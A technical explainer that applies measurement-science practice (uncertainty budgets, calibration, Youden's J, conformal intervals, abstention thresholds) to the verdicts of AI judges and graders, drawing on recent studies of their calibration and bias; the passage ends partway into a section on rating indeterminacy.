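# How automated AI judges and graders should report uncertainty in their verdicts

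## Treating a verdict as a measurement

An AI judge is an AI system that assesses a piece of work, such as another model's answer or a student's essay, and returns a verdict, which is a label, a score, or a preference between two answers. A grader is a judge that gives marks or decides whether the work passes. Most judges don't report how much to trust their verdicts. Metrology, the science of measurement, has dealt with this problem in physical instruments for decades, and much of its practice also applies to judges.

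Suppose a language model answers a question about the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and a judge returns "pass". A pharmacist who reads that verdict does not know whether the judge checked the dose or mostly rewarded a clear and careful tone. She also does not know whether the judge would pass the same answer on a second run, how often it passes answers with a wrong dose, or whether this answer passed narrowly or easily. If somebody once compared the judge with human experts, she does not know which experts, on what kind of question, or how much they disagreed among themselves. A written justification from the judge helps less than she might expect, because it comes from the same system as the verdict and may share its mistakes.

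Most judges in 2026 are large language models. The operator supplies the item, a rubric and sometimes a reference answer, and asks for a verdict in a fixed form, such as a label ("pass", "unsafe", "supported by the source"), a score from 1 to 5, or the better of two answers. A reward model is a judge whose scores are used to train another model. It returns only a number, on a scale with no natural unit, and developers usually fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers. AI developers use judges to score benchmarks, supply rewards in training, pick the best of many candidate answers and look for unsafe behaviour before a release. Education authorities use graders to mark exam answers, and fact-checkers can consult judges on whether a claim is true.

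### What a measurement result contains

By early 1979, 21 national laboratories had answered a questionnaire from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures about how to state uncertainty. Almost all wanted a single international procedure, but they did not agree on what it should be. This work eventually led to a guide known as the GUM, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) now maintains as a set of documents. The core text is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), and JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) is a short introduction to the set.

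In that introduction, JCGM describes measurement as an experimental or computational process that estimates the true value of a property by comparing it with a standard. The process includes a statement of uncertainty and supports a decision. The property may belong to a virtual object. An AI judge fits most of this description, but its operators usually leave out the comparison with a standard and the statement of uncertainty.

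Treating a verdict as a measurement starts with defining the measurand, the quantity to be measured. How fully to define it depends on the accuracy needed. In JCGM's example, measuring a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre requires specifying the temperature and pressure, because both affect its length. Neither matters if the measurement only needs to be accurate to the nearest millimetre. "Quality of the answer" is similarly underspecified as a measurand. "The share of these answers that a panel of three hospital pharmacists would call correct on dosage" is much closer, though it still doesn't specify how the panel settles a split vote. A vague definition adds uncertainty that more grading cannot reduce.

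The next step is to assign each input a standard uncertainty, which is the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to it, expressed as a standard deviation. There are two ways to estimate it. A Type A evaluation uses repeated observations. If n independent readings have standard deviation s, the standard uncertainty of their mean is s/√n. A Type B evaluation uses other knowledge, such as a manufacturer's specification or earlier data. If an error is known only to lie within ±a, with no reason to favour any value in that range, its standard uncertainty is a/√3.

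In a voltmeter example, JCGM treats uncertainty from the manufacturer's specification the same way as uncertainty from the laboratory's own readings. Repeated readings average 0.928571 volts, with a Type A uncertainty of 12 microvolts. The manufacturer's accuracy limits are ±15 microvolts at that reading, which gives a Type B uncertainty of 15/√3, or 8.7 microvolts. The combined uncertainty is √(12² + 8.7²), or about 15 microvolts.

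The general rule needs a measurement model, which is a formula y = f(x₁, …, x_N) that leads from the inputs to the measurand. Write cᵢ for the change in y when input xᵢ rises by one unit (the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ). For independent inputs, the combined standard uncertainty u(y) follows from

u(y)² = c₁²u(x₁)² + c₂²u(x₂)² + … + c_N²u(x_N)²

This is the law of propagation of uncertainty. It uses a straight-line approximation to f, so when f is strongly curved or the distributions have odd shapes, metrologists instead simulate by drawing many random values for the inputs and looking at the spread of the results.

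Here is the same calculation for a grader, with invented numbers. The measurand is the average mark, from 1 to 5, that a large panel of trained examiners would give one essay. Ten runs of the grader average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the mean has a standard uncertainty of 0.16. The grader has also marked a calibration set, a collection of essays that each have a reference label, which is a trusted mark from human examiners. On that set, the grader's marks were 0.4 too high on average, with a standard uncertainty of 0.12. The corrected mark is 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2, and its standard uncertainty is √(0.16² + 0.12²) = 0.20.

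This uncertainty is too small, because the 0.4 is an average over essays and the grader's generosity varies from one essay to another. Suppose that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 after subtracting the examiners' own noise and the run-to-run noise, which the 0.16 already covers. We don't know how far this essay departs from the average, so the departure enters the calculation as another input, with a best estimate of zero and an uncertainty of 0.5. The combined uncertainty becomes √(0.16² + 0.12² + 0.5²) = 0.54. JCGM warns against leaving out any source that contributes meaningfully, and the one omitted here is larger than the other two combined. An uncertainty budget, which lists each source with its size and contribution, makes such an omission easier to spot.

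The last step is to report the standard uncertainty, either on its own or multiplied by a stated coverage factor k to give an interval. With k = 2 and a roughly normal distribution, the interval should contain the measurand about 95% of the time. For the essay, that interval is 2.1 to 4.3, compared with 2.8 to 3.6 before the missing source of uncertainty was included. JCGM discourages writing a standard uncertainty with a "±" sign, because readers tend to take it for an interval with high coverage. A benchmark score printed as "71 ± 2" has this problem when the report doesn't explain what the 2 is. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) covers how to get from an interval to a pass or a fail, using decision rules and guard bands (safety margins inside the limit).

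### Errors that repetition does not remove

Averaging reduces random error, which varies from one reading to the next, but leaves systematic error unchanged. If a grader favours long essays, averaging a hundred runs on one long essay will give a very stable mark that is too high. A language model at its most deterministic settings may return the same score every time, but a run-to-run spread of zero is no evidence that the score is right.

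The GUM recommends correcting for a known systematic effect and then including the uncertainty of the correction. JCGM's rules treat widening the interval to cover a correctable bias as bad practice, except in special circumstances. A bias that nobody has noticed cannot enter the calculation, so it makes the result wrong by more than the stated uncertainty suggests. This is a reason to keep checking a judge on new material.

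Type A and Type B describe how somebody obtained a number, so they do not correspond to "random" and "systematic". An error can also be random in one use and systematic in the next. The grader's measured generosity of 0.4 depends partly on which essays happened to be in the calibration set. Once the exam authority subtracts 0.4 from ten thousand essay scores, the chance error in that figure becomes a fixed error in every score, and averaging the scores does not reduce it.

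JCGM illustrates how much shared errors can matter. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. All ten share the standard's error, so the uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm, about three times the 0.32 ohm it would be if the errors were independent. When inputs share an error, the propagation formula needs additional terms for their correlation. A thousand verdicts from one judge are more like the ten resistors than like a thousand independent readings. The same is true, to some degree, of verdicts from several judges that share a base model.

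### Two meanings of calibration

In metrology, calibration is a comparison with a reference. CFMetrologie's *What is a calibration?* reproduces the two-step definition from the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), the field's standard dictionary. The laboratory first establishes how the instrument's readings relate to the values of measurement standards, including the uncertainties of both. It then uses that relation to turn later readings into results. The correction of 0.4 marks above is a calibration of this kind.

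Machine-learning researchers usually call a judge's confidence calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts that the judge gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A judge that doesn't state probabilities can't be calibrated in this sense, no matter how carefully someone has compared its verdicts with a reference.

A judge's confidence can be well calibrated even if the judge cannot tell good answers from bad ones. If half the answers in a set are correct, a judge that gives every answer a 50% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated on that set. Conversely, a judge may rank good answers above bad ones nearly every time but state 99% confidence where 85% would be accurate. Checking either property requires reference labels, so an operator without them cannot claim either.

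### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

A two-by-two table is enough to compare a pass-or-fail judge with a reference. Suppose experts label 200 answers and the judge then grades them (the numbers are again invented).

| | Experts: correct | Experts: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 90 | 20 |
| Judge: fail | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the judge marks positive, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that it marks negative, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives 0.70. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests.

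J is the gap between the judge's pass rate for correct answers (90%) and its pass rate for incorrect ones (20%). If a model improves so that ten more of every hundred answers are correct, this judge's pass rate rises by only seven points. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0. On a set where 90% of answers are correct, it would still agree with the experts 90% of the time, so the agreement rate alone would not show that it can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

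These figures are measurements too. With 100 items for each, the standard uncertainty is 0.03 for the sensitivity and 0.04 for the specificity. The two come from different answers, so the propagation formula applies directly and gives J, which is 0.70, a standard uncertainty of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. This uncertainty assumes that the experts' labels are correct, and it covers only the kind of answers that were in the set.

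The pharmacist can now get part of what she wanted if she also knows what share of the answers are correct. When half are correct, 90 of the 110 passes in the table are deserved, so a pass is right 82% of the time. If a weaker model gets only 10% of its answers correct, then out of 1,000 answers the judge passes 90 of the 100 correct ones and 180 of the 900 incorrect ones. A pass is then right only 33% of the time, even though the judge and its error rates have not changed. How often a pass is right therefore depends on the answers being graded, so no fixed "accuracy" for the judge applies to every job.

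### Labels are not quantities

A metrologist might object that most of these verdicts are not measurements, because "pass" is what the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) calls a nominal property, one that has no magnitude. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vocabulary's third edition explicitly excludes nominal properties from measurement, reserves the word "examination" for them, and says that the uncertainty of an examination is not a measurement uncertainty. Metrologists disagree about this. Publications from the US national metrology institute and its counterpart in New Zealand treat classification as a type of measurement. The 2023 draft of the fourth edition (JCGM, 2023) includes a chapter on nominal properties, and the document number in the Slovenian standards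 body's catalogue entry (SIST, *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, 2026) suggests that the text was still a draft this year.

The VIM does count scores from 1 to 5 as quantities, but only ordinal ones, like its example of abdominal pain rated from zero to five. Differences between ordinal values have no physical meaning, so the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. The essay calculation above treated these steps as equal when it averaged and subtracted marks.

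Much of the difficulty goes away when the measurand is a property of many items. The share of 1,000 answers that experts would call correct is an ordinary number between 0 and 1, so the GUM applies to it as it stands. Metrologists need something new for the verdict on one item, because a single "pass" has no magnitude.

Bilson and colleagues, most of whom work at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's metrology institute, propose that a classifier should return a probability for every possible class. This list of probabilities serves the same purpose as the probability distribution for a measured quantity. The uncertainty has five sources: errors in the training data, inputs that do not determine the class, the choice of model, the fitted parameters, and errors in the new input. A later calculation that uses the classifier's output should use the whole list, because the list cannot be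 reconstructed from any single summary figure.

Their comparison of seven summary figures shows that very different verdicts can share the same number. Suppose two verdicts over six classes both give 50% to the top class, but one gives 10% to each of the other five, while the other gives 46% to the runner-up and 1% to each of the rest. A judge that reports only its verdict and its confidence would print the same thing for both. Entropy, a common measure that here runs from 0 for certainty to 1 for complete ignorance, is 0.84 for the scattered verdict and 0.50 for the two-way split. Wilcox's variation ratio, which depends only on the top probability, is 0.60 for both. For a plain 75/25 verdict the seven figures range from 0.33 to 0.81, so "uncertainty 0.5" means little until the author names the statistic. All seven also ignore order, so a grader split between 1 and 5 would get the same figure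 as one split between 3 and 4, which is hard to defend for exam marks. For a pass-or-fail judge, it seems better to print the simple probability.

None of this helps if the probabilities are bad, and they can get worse faster than the labels do. Bilson and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise types of land cover from 2020 satellite data. It mislabelled 1.2% of other pixels from 2020 and 5.7% of pixels from 2021. They also scored its probabilities on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than quoting how common each class is. That score rose from 0.08 to 0.57. The probabilities had lost much of their value while most labels were still right, presumably because some of the wrong labels came with high confidence. A judge checked on last year's model outputs faces a similar risk.

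The operator of a commercial language model is also worse off than these researchers because they cannot inspect the judge's training data or parameters, and so cannot work out most of the five sources by examining the model. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, a review by Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), notes that a learned model can serve as a measurement model but usually has no straightforward physical interpretation. It also describes a thermometer that suggests a way around this problem. High temperatures make thermocouples drift, so the National Physical Laboratory built one with a small metal ingot inside. The metal melts at a known temperature, so each melting provides a new point for recalibration. For a judge, the equivalent would be items with settled labels, mixed into the real work at regular intervals.

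### When the reference is human opinion

The reference labels for a judge usually come from human raters, who disagree with each other and change their minds, so the labels are less stable than a physical reference such as the melting point of a metal. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) quantifies this variation. It proposes that AI benchmarks are measuring instruments, and that anyone who uses one to compare two systems should state its precision and its resolution, the smallest difference it can detect.

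Their test case was WS353, a much-cited set of 353 word pairs. At least 13 people had rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 10, and the average rating was treated as the correct score. The standard deviation of the ratings for a pair averaged 1.7. Welty and colleagues then asked new raters which of two word pairs was more similar, and found that the benchmark's ordering was 95% reliable only where the two average ratings differed by at least 1.8 points. About 46% of all possible comparisons have a smaller difference. When they collected the ratings again, the average for "Arafat" and "peace" was 1.19, down from 6.73 in the original set. The reference score had changed because the news had changed, not because any rater had made a mistake.

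Welty and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that WS353 cannot separate four published systems, whose correlations with the average ratings ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. They compared each system with the raters one at a time and found that the results varied by more than 0.1 from rater to rater. But their significance test appears to treat the results for two systems as unrelated samples, even though both systems were compared with the same raters. A harsh or eccentric rater lowers both systems' scores, and this shared error largely cancels in the difference between them, just as resistors calibrated against the same faulty standard can still be compared correctly with each other. When the researchers collected the ratings again, the scores changed a great deal, but the order of the four systems stayed the same. WS353 may therefore be tolerable for judging which of two systems is better,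 even if it is poor at measuring how good each one is.

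## The confidence a judge attaches to a single verdict

A language model produces text, so an operator who wants the class probabilities that Bilson and colleagues recommend must first extract them from the judge. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different probabilities for the same verdict.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a judge must answer "A" or "B", the operator can compare the raw scores l_A and l_B that the model gives those two tokens:

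p(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B))

The confidence is the larger of p(A) and p(B). It requires no extra computation, but many vendors do not expose the token probabilities it depends on. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) note in *VERDI* that in March 2026 Anthropic offered none for any Claude model, and that OpenAI withheld them for its reasoning models whenever reasoning was on.

The operator can instead prompt the judge to output a confidence score, say from 0 to 100, with its verdict. This works with any model. Or the operator can run the judge ten times, at a setting that lets its answers vary, and count the verdicts. If eight of the ten runs favor A, the confidence in A is 80%. This takes ten times as much compute, and a judge that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%.

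*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. Its main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of verdicts with similar confidence. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 50% of pairs. Its calibration error was 39 points when it stated its confidence, 45 with token probabilities and 47 with repeated runs. For the weaker Mistral-Nemo, stated confidence was the worst method, at 74 points, and token probabilities were the best, at 65. Even the most accurate of the 14 models, which was right 77% of the time, had a calibration error of 12 points when it stated its confidence.

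Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer judges do much better. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-6 Astra state a probability for each label on the same benchmark. It was right on 93% of pairs, and only 2% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was less reliable, with 68% of its errors on JudgeBench made at 90% confidence or more, compared with 25% of GPT-6's. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, also finds that the newest flagship models' yes-or-no verdicts capture more of the information in their stated confidence than earlier models' verdicts did.

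Accurate models can still be poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on their confidence in their own answers, a slightly different task from judging. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a calibrated random baseline.

An operator with reference labels can correct a judge's probabilities, but the correction may hold only for the task that supplied the labels. Li and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which uses a single number to sharpen or soften all of a judge's probabilities. They fitted it on a small pilot set for each of three tasks. On new items, it improved the probabilities for checking facts against evidence but worsened them for both sets of preference pairs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines the harder case of applying a correction from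 one task to another, and points out that it can fail even when nobody is trying to game the judge.

### Signals from the judge's reasoning

Qi and colleagues at the job site Indeed wanted a confidence score for judges that check claims against a document and return their verdicts in JSON. On two public benchmarks, between 99.4% and 100% of the token probabilities were above 0.999. They argue that a token probability reflects how naturally the text continues, while the verdict's reliability depends on the evidence. If a judge has just written that it found no support for a claim, "no" is almost the only word that fits, whether or not the judge searched the document properly.

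VERDI therefore ignores the verdict token and looks at the reasoning. In the paper's example, a model has written that a job applicant has five years of Python experience, led a team of twelve and holds a cloud-computing certificate. The judge finds the first and third claims in the résumé but not the second. It answers "no", because its instructions fail any text with an unsupported claim. VERDI then computes three numbers:

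- Step-verdict alignment is the share of reasoning steps that point the same way as the verdict. Only the step about the team supports "no", so by the paper's definition this should be 1/3, although the paper prints 2/3.
- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side, here 2/3.
- The evidence grounding score is the share of quoted passages that really occur in the source, weighted by length. It is also 2/3 here.

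A logistic regression, fitted on verdicts with reference labels, combines these signals with counts of words, hedging words, negations and quotations. The example also shows why the signals need fitting. Under the judge's instructions, "no" is clearly the right answer, but the mixed findings make it look doubtful.

Qi and colleagues report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means none, and a value below 0.5 means wrong verdicts tend to get more confidence than correct ones. Each cell gives the AUROC for token probabilities first and for VERDI second.

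| Judge | SummEval (news summaries) | FEVER (general claims) | SciFact (biomedical claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none / 0.76 | none / 0.66 | none / 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.70 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.42 / 0.65 | 0.42 / 0.65 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.48 / 0.56 | not tested |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to token probabilities, because VERDI learns from labels and the baseline does not. An AUROC of 0.33 still contains information, although Qi and colleagues argue that saturated values leave nothing for a fitted correction to use. AUROC depends only on order, so someone with the same labels could reverse the ranking. For Qwen3.5-27B on SummEval, this would give about 0.67, slightly better than VERDI. Relying on the reversal would be strange, though, since nothing ensures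 that the next judge errs in the same direction.

Token probabilities also did well on some of Indeed's own data. They scored 0.91 on whether a text makes any claims about the applicant, compared with 0.81 for VERDI. VERDI scored higher on whether those claims are accurate (0.83 against 0.72) and on job details (0.92 against 0.71). On whether a text overpromises, VERDI scored 0.46, while asking the judge for its confidence scored 0.74.

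The paper's main idea, that a judge in error often contradicts its own reasoning, explains only part of the result. On the Indeed data for GPT-4.1-mini, step-verdict alignment alone reached 0.70, while the simple counts alone reached 0.84, as good as the full method, though the counts do not carry over well to other material. On FEVER, 59% of the errors came with reasoning that mostly agreed with the verdict, because the judge had misread the evidence and then reasoned consistently from that misreading.

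Confidence scores with a moderate AUROC can still save a lot of checking. On three rubrics judged by GPT-5.4-mini, Qi and colleagues set the cut-off that maximises Youden's J, counting a wrong verdict as the positive case. Sending the flagged verdicts, 18% to 23% of the total, to a person caught 71% to 88% of the errors.

### Prediction intervals for ratings

For a rating from 1 to 5, a probability of being exactly right is less useful than a range. Conformal prediction turns a judge's past errors into such a range, and it does not need to assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied it to judges' ratings. In its simplest form it works like this:

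1. Take n calibration items that people have already rated, and let the judge rate them too.
2. For each item, compute the error, which is the distance between the judge's score and the human rating.
3. Sort the errors from small to large. For a target coverage of 1 − α, pick the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 items and a 90% target, that is position 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. Use that error, q, as the half-width. A new score ŷ becomes the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

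If the 90th smallest error is 1, a score of 4 becomes "3 to 5".

The method assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new item could swap places with any calibration item without changing the statistics. If this holds, the new item's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, in which case the interval contains the human rating. This guarantee holds even for a poor judge, because larger calibration errors produce a larger q.

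This simple version gives every item the same width. Sheng and colleagues tested nine refinements. Most of these use the judge's token scores for the ratings 1 to 5 to vary the width from item to item. They also rounded the ends outwards to ratings that people can give, so that 2.2 to 3.9 becomes 2 to 4. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with the refinement they considered the best compromise. The target is 90%, and an interval spanning the whole scale would have a width of 4.

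| What the judge rated | Average width | Coverage before rounding | Coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency | 0.7 | 91% | 92% |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.9 | 89% | 91% |
| Summaries: relevance | 2.0 | 90% | 93% |
| Summaries: coherence | 2.6 | 90% | 93% |
| Reasoning: e-SNLI | 1.7 | 84% | 90% |
| Reasoning: GSM8K | 2.1 | 85% | 87% |
| Reasoning: DROP | 2.4 | 85% | 89% |
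| Reasoning: CosmosQA | 2.9 | 86% | 89% |

Coverage probably fell short on the reasoning tasks at least partly because some step in the more elaborate method breaks the guarantee, for instance by using the same items both to fit the interval and to calibrate it. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the cause is the size of those sets, which have only about 200 items each, half of them for calibration. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the argument above holds for small calibration sets too. Random splits make the items exchangeable, so the average coverage over 30 splits should not be 85%.

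A narrow interval is also weaker evidence of a good judge than it seems. GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores were off by 2.0 points on average, and their correlation with the human ratings was only 0.22. Yet its fluency intervals are less than one point wide, and their midpoints are off by only 0.5. These intervals are useful, but the judge contributed little to them. The method likely learned from the calibration set that people gave most summaries similar marks for fluency.

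*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern for the same four criteria. Its prediction sets contained on average 4.47 to 4.99 of the five possible ratings for fluency and consistency, and 2.82 to 4.51 for coherence and relevance. Coverage met the target for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, but a set that nearly always includes every rating meets it easily. The two studies may differ because they handle bias differently. If a judge marks everything two points too low, an interval centred on its raw score must be very wide to reach the human rating, while a method that first learns the correction can produce a narrow one. JCGM's advice to correct a known bias instead of widening the interval applies here too. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), intervals for judges of images and text had to average 3.05 points wide to reach 90% coverage,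 even with one of the learned methods.

An interval can be unreliable even when it combines several judges. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, averages the endpoints of several judges' intervals, giving more weight to judges that have tended to agree with the group. Averaging removes the coverage guarantee, so Liu measures how far human ratings fall outside the merged interval on a further set of items, and widens the interval accordingly. The weights are questionable because judges that share a mistake also agree with each other.

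The 90% coverage is an average over all items. Suppose four fifths of the answers are short and their intervals contain the human rating 97.5% of the time, while the intervals for long answers contain it 60% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, but anyone who grades only long answers gets 60% coverage. An operator can calibrate long answers separately if there are enough labels for them.

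The guarantee also no longer holds when new items stop resembling the calibration set, for example because a new model writes the answers. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration items that resemble the new ones. The method needs enough unlabelled examples from the new domain to estimate the shift, and its prediction sets may grow when the shift is severe. Reweighting handles a change in the mix of items, but the operator needs new labels to detect that the judge has begun to make different errors on the same kind of item. *CS-WCP* (2026), which deals with an uncertain mix of traffic, advises users to treat a large set as an abstention instead of forcing a single verdict.

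### Judges that abstain

A judge abstains when it declines to give a verdict, usually so that a person or a stronger judge can decide. Abstention lets the operator promise a certain error rate among the verdicts the judge does give. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this approach to judges that mark factual answers true or false without seeing a reference answer.

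They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the two token probabilities, which is low when one of them is close to 1. The judge's verdict counts only if the entropy is below a threshold. To set the threshold, they take calibration items with known labels and count, for each candidate threshold, how many verdicts it would accept and how many of those are wrong. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so they use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would produce so few errors at least 5% of the time. With 10 errors in 200 accepted verdicts, the observed rate is 5% and the bound is about 8.3%. They choose the most permissive threshold whose bound stays within the error limit. Strict limits need many labels, because even with no errors, it takes 59 accepted verdicts to bring the bound below 5%.

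When the judge is too uncertain, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It then uses a second threshold to decide whether to accept the new verdict or abstain. The table shows the share of verdicts accepted with Qwen3-14B as the judge. The last column is for answers by Llama-3.1-70B, and the others are for answers by a small model, Qwen3-8B.

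| Question set | 5% error limit | 10% limit | 20% limit | 20% limit, no search | 20% limit, larger model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% | 15% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 86% | 35% | 53% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 81% | 14% | 51% |

The average error rate stayed within the limit in every configuration, but where the table shows 100%, the judge met the limit without abstaining. With search results, the judge is right on 88% of the PopQA answers, so it can accept everything and still meet a 20% limit. At a 5% limit, which is closer to what a pharmacist would want, it abstains on most items in every set. A better uncertainty signal reduces abstention. On HotpotQA, fine-tuning an adapter on a judge's internal state to predict its errors raised the share of accepted verdicts from 4% to 44% at one of the stricter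 limits.

The proof of the guarantee covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches through many pairs of thresholds, so Badshah and colleagues also offer a stricter version that allows for the search. The error limit applies to accepted verdicts as a whole, so passes could be wrong more often than fails. In the main experiments, the "true" labels came from another language model that compared each answer with reference answers, so the experiments bound disagreement with that model. When Badshah and colleagues instead required answers to match the reference text exactly, the share of verdicts accepted on Natural Questions at a 15% limit fell from 56% to zero, partly because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

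In one realistic test of the calibration, the error rates stayed within the limits three months later, even though the same searches returned largely different pages. But according to the paper, recalibration is needed whenever the task, the judge or the model being evaluated changes. A developer who uses such a judge to compare successive models would therefore need new labels for each model.

Escalation also adds work, because each escalated item requires a search. At the 20% limit on TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of the items without a search, while the smaller, cheaper Qwen3-4B settled only 9%.

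Li and colleagues measured the monetary cost of escalating uncertain verdicts to a more expensive judge. Their first judge, JEV, is a typed decision model, which takes a text and a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, while GPT-6 Astra costs about $12. JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders, and its verdict stood if the averaged probability was at least 0.9. Otherwise, the pair was escalated to GPT-6. This rule escalated 31% of 1,610 new pairs, including 85% of the pairs JEV got wrong. The two judges together were right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone.

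The saving depends heavily on the kind of comparison being judged. On RewardBench, which consists mostly of ordinary chat, safety and coding comparisons, the system escalated 25% of pairs. On the harder JudgeBench, it escalated 65% and saved only a third of the fee. In a live test on two new sets where JEV alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but had to escalate 74% of pairs to do so. Li and colleagues had chosen the thresholds for that test on 100 labelled pairs per set, requiring a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy to stay within two points. In simulations with a similar number of labels, the lost accuracy exceeded two points about 5% of the time under this rule, compared with 40% to 50% of the time under a rule that used the plain estimate.

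No confidence threshold helps when confidence is unrelated to accuracy. On general answers with no source to check against, JEV agreed with 54% of the human labels on whether an answer contained invented facts. Its average confidence was 91%, and its AUROC for detecting its own errors was 0.50, the same as chance.

### Calibrated judges can still be biased

Suppose half of all answers are plainly worded and half are emotional, and a judge is right on 90% of the plain ones and 70% of the emotional ones. If it gives every verdict 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated overall, even though it judges emotional answers less accurately. Calibration compares average confidence with average accuracy, so the judge's overconfidence on emotional answers cancels out its underconfidence on plain ones.

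Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models, including JEV, and seven language-model judges for bias. They gave each judge pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then made a change that should not affect the verdict, such as reordering the answers, altering the tone or adding an invented citation. In one further test, they broke the better answer's reasoning, which should change the verdict. Judges sometimes change their verdict when they see the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted those changes. They called a judge biased in a test if, after this subtraction, it reacted wrongly to clearly more than 5% of prompts.

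Every typed decision model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests, and one was biased in eight. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may not reflect bias, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the new versions and may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional. Swapping the order of the two answers is a cleaner test because it leaves their wording unchanged, and it changed 8% to 24% of verdicts, depending on the model.

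Better calibration did not go with less bias. On everyday questions, D1 and Perplexity Decider had the smallest calibration errors, at 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the tests, they reacted wrongly to 11.7 and 11.2 of every 100 prompts. Solar Decide had the largest calibration error, 0.25, but the fewest wrong reactions, 7.8 per 100. That does not make it the best judge, because its confidence averaged 90% while it was right 67% of the time. It also changed about one verdict in ten when given the same prompt again, which makes its biases harder to detect.

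A judge's confidence helps identify verdicts that are vulnerable to some biases. In most tests, an irrelevant change flipped 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. A confidence threshold would therefore send most of the vulnerable verdicts to a second judge. However, emotional tone and citations on the better answer also flipped confident verdicts.

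A second judge may not correct those errors either. The language-model judges of 2026 barely react to the order of the answers, but tone and citations affect them about as much as they affect the typed decision models, and both kinds of judge tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts. Order bias is easier to fix, because asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes it by construction, though this takes twice as many queries.

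## Verdicts with no single right answer

A judge's confidence is usually the probability that its verdict matches the correct label, which assumes that only one label is correct. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a sarcastic friend, and it replies, "I told you so, you absolute idiot." One careful reader may call this toxic, another may call it harmless, and a third may find both labels reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and finds that ignoring it can lead an operator to choose the wrong judge.

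### What a forced choice hides

Operators often check a judge by having several people rate each item, taking the majority label as the reference, and counting how often the judge's verdict matches it. Each rater must choose one label, even if two seem reasonable. Raters could instead mark every label they would accept. For a yes-or-no question, this "response set" can be yes, no, or both.

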